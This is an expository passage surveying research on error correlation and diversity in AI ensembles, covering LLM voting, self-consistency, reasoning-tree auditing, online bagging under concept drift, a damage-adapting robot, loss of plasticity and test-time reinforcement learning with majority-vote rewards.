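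Compression cannot identify the process that produced a text. Quicksort and Mergesort give identical output, so their compression distance would be as small as the distance between two copies of one program. Different instructions or sampling settings could also increase the distance between two copies of a model. The association was weaker with the common compressors gzip and bzip2, which detect less of the structure in a response. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with fixed answers, so their results don't show whether the measure works for agents that use tools or exchange messages.

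### When a mixed group does better

In some studies, voting did beat the best member. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to label speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three used the same underlying model with different examples or context. They were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. Each classifier shared between 70% and 76% of its errors with at least one other. A vote can therefore help even when most errors overlap, provided that the members are about equally accurate.

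Small language models can sometimes outperform larger ones by voting together. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) reports this for detecting emotions in text. It restates the two conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that voters be better than chance and independent. Results from the council classifiers suggest that voters need not be fully independent.

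Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, gives a more precise condition for two models. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right and d the share that only the stronger one gets right. The difference d − r is exactly the gap in their accuracy. If a combined vote rescues a fraction α of the questions in r and spoils a fraction γ of those in d, accuracy changes by approximately

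αr − γd.

This leaves out rare cases in which the vote changes the result on questions that both models get right or both get wrong.

Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models. Each model answered every question 24 times, and the stronger model's answers had 60% of the weight in each pair's vote. On a set of 3,000 graduate-level questions, the vote on average corrected the stronger model's wrong answer on 34% of the questions in r and replaced its right answer with a wrong one on 17% of those in d. At these rates, adding the weaker model helps if r is more than about half of d.

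Suppose the stronger model is 70% accurate, the weaker one is 65% accurate, and only the weaker one is right on 8% of the questions. Then only the stronger model is right on 13%, and the vote gains about half a percentage point. If the weaker model is instead 55% accurate and the 8% stays the same, only the stronger model is right on 23%, and the vote loses about 1.2 points.

Voting improved on the stronger model for 20 of the 45 pairs on these questions. It did so for only 11 pairs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that were easier for the models, and for 7 on digital-forensics tasks, where the models often differed widely in accuracy. The ordinary correlation between two models' errors barely predicted which pairs would gain, because it also depends on how accurate the models are.

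Ali's formula predicted the ranking of pairs on GPQA Diamond only moderately well (rank correlation 0.51), and its estimates of the gain were less accurate than assuming no gain. When labelled questions are available, testing the vote directly is better. With just two answers per model, a direct test ranked the pairs on the 3,000 questions more accurately than the formula did (0.90 versus 0.73).

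A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. A committee can require more votes to approve something when a false approval would be harmful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that thresholds based on measured error correlations reduced the loss from mistakes by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Thresholds that assumed independent errors reduced it by 12.9%, so most of the benefit came from changing the threshold, even without measuring correlations.

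No voting threshold helps much if the voters almost never disagree. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks. When all three gave advice on a stock, they unanimously said "buy" at least about 96% of the time. Zhang calculates an error correlation of 0.96 and a majority accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for independent models with the same individual accuracy. Asking all three was therefore hardly better than asking one. The correlation does not explain why they agreed, since any three advisers who always say "buy" are right and wrong on the same days.

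### Sampling one model repeatedly

Self-consistency, an alternative to combining different models, asks the best model the same question many times and takes its most common answer. This corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the correct answer will almost certainly win a large enough vote, but if the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will win instead.

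In Ali's data, Google's Gemma-4-31B was right 66.1% of the time with a single answer and 69.0% when 24 of its answers were put to a vote. Adding 24 answers from Qwen3.6-27B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, raised this to 70.8%. Voting over repeated answers thus added 2.9 percentage points and the second model another 1.8, though part of the second gain might have come from doubling the number of answers.

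Different prompts seem to be a poor substitute for a different model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to make one model's errors in a mathematics competition less correlated by assigning it different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that different prompts hardly reduced shared failures in generated code.

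Studies disagree on whether combining answers from different models works better than asking one model repeatedly. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), one model combined several draft answers into a final one. Judges preferred its answers to a reference 65.7% of the time when all the drafts came from one strong model, and 59.1% when they came from a mixture of models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) found that, for the same total number of answers, mixed groups drawn from 15 models generally did better than one model asked repeatedly, provided the groups' membership met certain conditions.

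The quality of the members probably explains much of the conflict. In the study where repetition won, the strong model scored 53.1% on its own, while the others listed scored between 25% and 44%. The study that favoured mixtures found that strong models complemented other strong models best, although a much weaker partner sometimes helped too. This fits Ali's condition, because when the gap in accuracy is large, the weaker models have many more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

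### Comparing the reasoning behind minority answers

A vote counts answers but ignores the reasons for them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the reasons to find cases where a minority is right. The program splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Where the reasoning diverges, another language model, the auditor, receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. In one arithmetic problem about pizza, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that added a person the problem never mentioned.

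Auditors tend to favour popular branches even when these are wrong, so Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on examples in which popularity did not reliably indicate the correct branch. Across four ways of organising groups of models and four benchmarks, their method was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. It also beat self-consistency with a single model.

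When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 82% of the time on AMC, a set of competition problems. A language model that judged the complete solutions did so 7% and 73% of the time. The auditor also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. At these rates, it improves on majority voting only if there are more than about 4 correct minorities for every 100 correct majorities on GSM8K, or about 10 on AMC.

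These experiments used small models, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points for a Llama model with three billion parameters but only 0.4 to 0.7 for a Qwen model with seven billion, whose majority votes were already 92% to 94% accurate. The method also cannot recover a solution that none of the models found. Because the auditor is a language model too, it may accept a mistake that it shares with the majority.

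## Systems that keep learning while in use

An online learning system updates itself after each new example, so its answers can change while people use it. This is useful because the right answers can change too. If a reader loses interest in football and takes up gardening, football articles are no longer the right ones for a news filter to recommend. Researchers use the term "concept drift" for changes over time in the inputs or their correct labels.

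Continued learning can make systems more different or more alike. Copies of a system learn different things if they see different examples, and are less likely to diverge if they see the same ones. Drift, a change in the rule being learned, also creates a new kind of shared failure, because all the systems that learned the old rule can become wrong at once.

### Online bagging

Ordinary bagging resamples a finished dataset, which is impossible when examples arrive one at a time and the system doesn't store them. In online bagging, which Oza and Russell described in 2001, each member of an ensemble draws a random whole number K for each new example and trains on the example K times. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution with average λ:

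probability that K = k: λ^k e^(−λ) / k!.

With the standard λ of 1, a member skips 37% of examples, sees 37% once and sees the rest more than once.

In *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*, Minku, White and Yao (2010) lowered λ, the average number of times an ensemble member trains on each example, to make the members more varied. A member trains on a given example at least once with probability 1 − e^(−λ), which is also the share of one member's examples that another member also trains on. This share is 63% when λ is 1, 9.5% when it is 0.1 and 0.5% when it is 0.005.

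To measure variety, they used the Q statistic. If two members are both right on a examples and both wrong on d, and each is the only one right on b and c examples respectively, then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

If two members are both right on 750 of 1,000 examples, both wrong on 50, and each the only one right on 100, then Q is 0.58. Q is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the members never differ. In the experiments, the average Q was close to 1 at the highest λ and close to 0 at the lowest.

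However, lowering λ also means that each member trains on fewer examples. After 1,000 examples, a member with a λ of 0.005 has trained on only about five. Some of the variety therefore comes from members having had very little training, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Before and after a drift

Minku and colleagues trained ensembles of 25 decision trees on six artificial problems, each with one drift halfway through. One problem was to decide whether a point lies inside a circle. After 1,000 examples, the circle's radius grew from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, which changed the correct label for about 16%, 38% or 66% of possible points. The researchers tried eight values of λ, from 0.0005 to 1, and repeated every combination 30 times.

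Before the drift, the least varied ensembles usually made the fewest errors. Soon after the drift, the best ensembles usually had a Q below 0.25. The table gives the number of problems, out of six, on which the best ensemble with a lower λ did significantly better than the standard one.

| Examples since the drift began | Mild drift | Medium drift | Severe drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
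| 250–500 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 500–1,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the varied ensembles, because the researchers picked the best of seven lower values of λ after seeing the results. How gradually the new rule replaced the old one made little difference.

Variety reduced the initial jump in errors, but the standard ensemble's errors then fell faster, and by the end it usually did as well as the varied ensemble or better. The varied ensemble probably did better early on because trees that have all learned the old rule well fail together wherever the rule has changed, while trees that have learned it only loosely have less to unlearn. But a tree that trains on one example in 200 is also slow to learn the new rule.

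### Keeping a varied ensemble in reserve

Minku and Yao built on this result in *DDD* (Diversity for Dealing with Drifts). Their method trains two ensembles at once. The low-diversity ensemble makes the predictions, while the high-diversity one keeps training but isn't used for predictions. A drift detector monitors the predictions and signals a drift when errors become much closer together.

After an alarm, the method keeps both ensembles and starts a new pair from scratch. The old high-diversity ensemble switches to a λ of 1 to learn the new rule quickly. The method then combines the votes of this ensemble and the old and new low-diversity ensembles, weighting each roughly in proportion to its accuracy since the alarm. Once the new low-diversity ensemble or the old high-diversity one becomes the most accurate, the method uses only that ensemble's predictions.

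Minku and Yao compared DDD with a method that discards its ensemble after an alarm and starts again. In tests after the drift, DDD was more accurate in 45% of cases, similar in 48% and less accurate in 7%. For mild drifts, it was more accurate in 67% of cases and never less accurate. For severe drifts, it was more accurate in 38% of cases and less accurate in 20%. When a change is both sudden and severe, a new ensemble usually does best because the old rule no longer helps.

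Some of the gain came from false alarms, after which the rival method discarded a good ensemble and DDD kept it. Keeping old models has this benefit however varied they are. DDD also did better than its rivals on electricity prices in New South Wales, and about equally well on credit-card data that probably contained no drift.

### A robot with 13,000 gaits

DDD keeps one ensemble in reserve, whereas Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a reserve of about 13,000 ways of walking. The robot's controller has 36 adjustable numbers, which set the size and timing of each joint's movement. The researchers sorted the gaits by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types for six legs.

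An algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait of each type, using a simulation of the undamaged robot:

1. Simulate 400 random gaits, note the type and speed of each, and store the fastest of each type.
2. Pick a stored gait at random, copy it, and give each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds to find its speed and type, which may differ from the original's.
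4. Store the copy if its type is still empty or if it is faster than the stored gait of that type. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for a total of 40 million simulated gaits.

This took about two weeks on one computer. A gait competes only with others of its own type, so one fast gait cannot displace the rest the way the most common solution can in reinforcement learning. Modifying good gaits also worked much better than sampling at random. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had found about 13,000 types of gait with an average speed of 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling had found 8,600 with an average of 0.06.

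The stored gaits may have similar settings even though they behave differently. Vassiliades and Mouret argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) that the best solutions of different types probably lie in one small part of the space of possible settings. If so, slightly changing one good gait can produce a good gait of another type.

When damage slows the robot down, it tests the stored gait with the highest predicted speed. It then revises its predictions for similar gaits. After the first test, the rule is approximately

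new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait).

Similarity to the tested gait is 1 for that gait itself and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. Suppose a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 metres per second reaches only 0.10 on the damaged robot. The prediction for a gait with a simulated speed of 0.38 and a similarity of 0.8 then drops to 0.14, while the prediction for a very different gait stays at 0.30, so the robot may try that one next. When choosing, the robot also adds a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

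The researchers tested six conditions on the real robot, running the whole procedure 40 times for each. They compared the results with a standard gait, in which two groups of three legs take turns.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
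| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 66 seconds and eight tested gaits to recover. The slowest 5% of recoveries took more than 134 seconds. The robot needed about 24 seconds when undamaged and 29 after the makeshift repair.

When the robot lost a leg, most of the previously fast gaits stopped working, but some that hardly used that leg still did well. In simulations, sorting gaits by six measurements chosen at random from a list of 63 gave broadly similar results to sorting them by leg use, even though leg use seems ideal for this kind of damage.

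Most of the benefit came from the stored gaits. In simulations with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second within 17 tests. Picking stored gaits at random reached 0.21, while a standard search through all possible settings of the 36 numbers reached 0.04.

The robot can recover only if it has stored a suitable solution. Cully and colleagues also damaged a robotic arm with eight joints in 14 ways. In 12 of these conditions, the arm got within five centimetres of its target in every run. In the other two, it did so in only 60% and 80% of runs, because it had not stored the movements it needed.

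### Loss of plasticity

The damaged robot chose among existing solutions without retraining a neural network. A network that keeps training for a long time can gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does worse on old tasks after learning new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

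In another experiment, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning helped. Once it had trained on all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

Loss of plasticity can occur even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot trained with a common form of reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt to walk, although the ground had never changed. Most units in its network had become almost inactive. The remaining activity was also less varied, which left fewer distinct features for new learning to build on.

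Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which gives a tiny fraction of little-used units new random weights at each step. This prevented the decline on CIFAR-100. Their results do not fully support their conclusion that only methods that keep adding variety to a network preserve its plasticity indefinitely. A penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. With the ant-like robot on unchanging ground, however, the penalty worked less well alone than combined with continual backpropagation. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also reports that deep linear networks, whose layers only add up weighted inputs, do not lose plasticity.

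An ensemble would probably offer little protection against this problem. The decline appeared across many architectures and settings, and in averages over 30 or more runs, so it seems to be what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Several networks that keep training in the same way could therefore all lose the ability to adapt, even if their errors differ. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

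### Models that train on their own majority answer

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before release. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method by Zuo and colleagues, lets a model keep training on questions without supplied answers. The model answers each question several times, and TTRL treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

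Like self-consistency, TTRL works when the most common answer is right, which it often is for questions with one solution. But if a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, TTRL could train it to stop giving the right one.

TTRL also penalises correct alternatives. If two answers are both correct, it rewards the more common one and treats the other as a mistake. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem. Ordinary RLVR rewards both correct answers, although it still tends towards mode collapse.

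Their method separates the question of whether an answer is correct from the question of how common it is. The model checks each distinct answer eight times by working backwards from it to see whether it fits the problem. If at least seven checks approve the answer, the method accepts it. If four or fewer do, it rejects the answer and gives no reward. An answer with five or six approvals earns the share of checks it passed, and the model checks it again later. When an accepted answer appears n times among eight samples, its reward is

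0.9 + 0.1 × 8/n.

An answer that appears once therefore earns 1.7, and one that appears all eight times earns 1.

Suppose a model gives answer A five times, B twice and C once, and A and B are correct. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's average, assuming the model's checks are right. As in RLVR, training favours answers with positive values.

| Answer | RLVR | TTRL | MS-TTRL |
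|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, five times) | +0.13 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| B (correct, twice) | +0.13 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| C (wrong, once) | −0.88 | −0.63 | −0.99 |

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of problem and tested it on new ones. It had to find networks of causes that explain experimental results, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit observations. A program had listed all the solutions in advance.

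| Task | Accuracy, TTRL | Solutions found, TTRL | Accuracy, MS-TTRL | Solutions found, MS-TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 99.9% | 36.9% | 95.8% | 61.7% |
| Blocks | 99.9% | 9.1% | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| Formulas | 84.5% | 26.0% | 97.0% | 48.0% |

On the first two tasks, a smaller Qwen model found exactly the same share of solutions after TTRL as the larger one. One would expect this if each model gave only one correct solution to each problem, however often it answered. The scores do not show whether the two models settled on the same solutions.

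Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, shows how persistent errors can be. After TTRL, it solved three of the 29 block problems in the test (10.34%) in each of five rounds, apparently the same three every time. MS-TTRL raised its accuracy to 78%. These figures do not include the model's accuracy before training, so TTRL may have created the errors or only preserved them.

When TTRL also counted the second most common answer as correct and gave extra weight to rare answers, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the causes task fell from almost 100% to 19%. An answer's rarity does not show whether it is an overlooked solution or a mistake.

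MS-TTRL has a similar weakness, because the same model produces and checks the answers. If it misinterprets a problem, it may accept its own wrong answer. The benefit was also smaller on a separate set of number problems, such as naming a prime within a given range. MS-TTRL found 44% of the solutions to these problems and TTRL found 34%, but the model had found more before either kind of training.

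### Copies of one agent with separate experience

TTRL makes a single model's answers less varied, but it could make two copies of that model differ more from each other. Suppose both copies give two correct answers, A and B, equally often. A may by chance be the majority answer in one copy's first samples and B in the other's. Further training would strengthen each copy's majority answer until it gave only that one, though the pair would still give both. If both copies instead start out giving A 60% of the time, A is the more common answer in 59% of groups of eight samples and B in 17%, with ties in the rest. Both copies would then usually settle on A, and they would share an error if A is wrong.

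Zhang and colleagues did not compare copies in this way, and their five rounds of testing appear to have differed only in the sampling of answers. Other experiments suggest that separate experience can have large or small effects. In online bagging, members that saw almost entirely different examples had nearly independent errors, but they were also poorly trained. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found that copies of the same base language model failed in nearly the same pattern even after safety training with different seeds.

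Many language-model agents learn without changing their weights, by saving notes about earlier tasks and adding them to later prompts. In Nogueira and colleagues' study of generated code, using different prompts hardly reduced shared failures, so notes about general strategy might not reduce them much either. But notes can also contain facts that the model lacks, such as how a particular company's software behaves, and these could prevent errors that a copy of the model without the notes would still make. None of these experiments measured how far such agents' methods and failures diverge as their notes accumulate.
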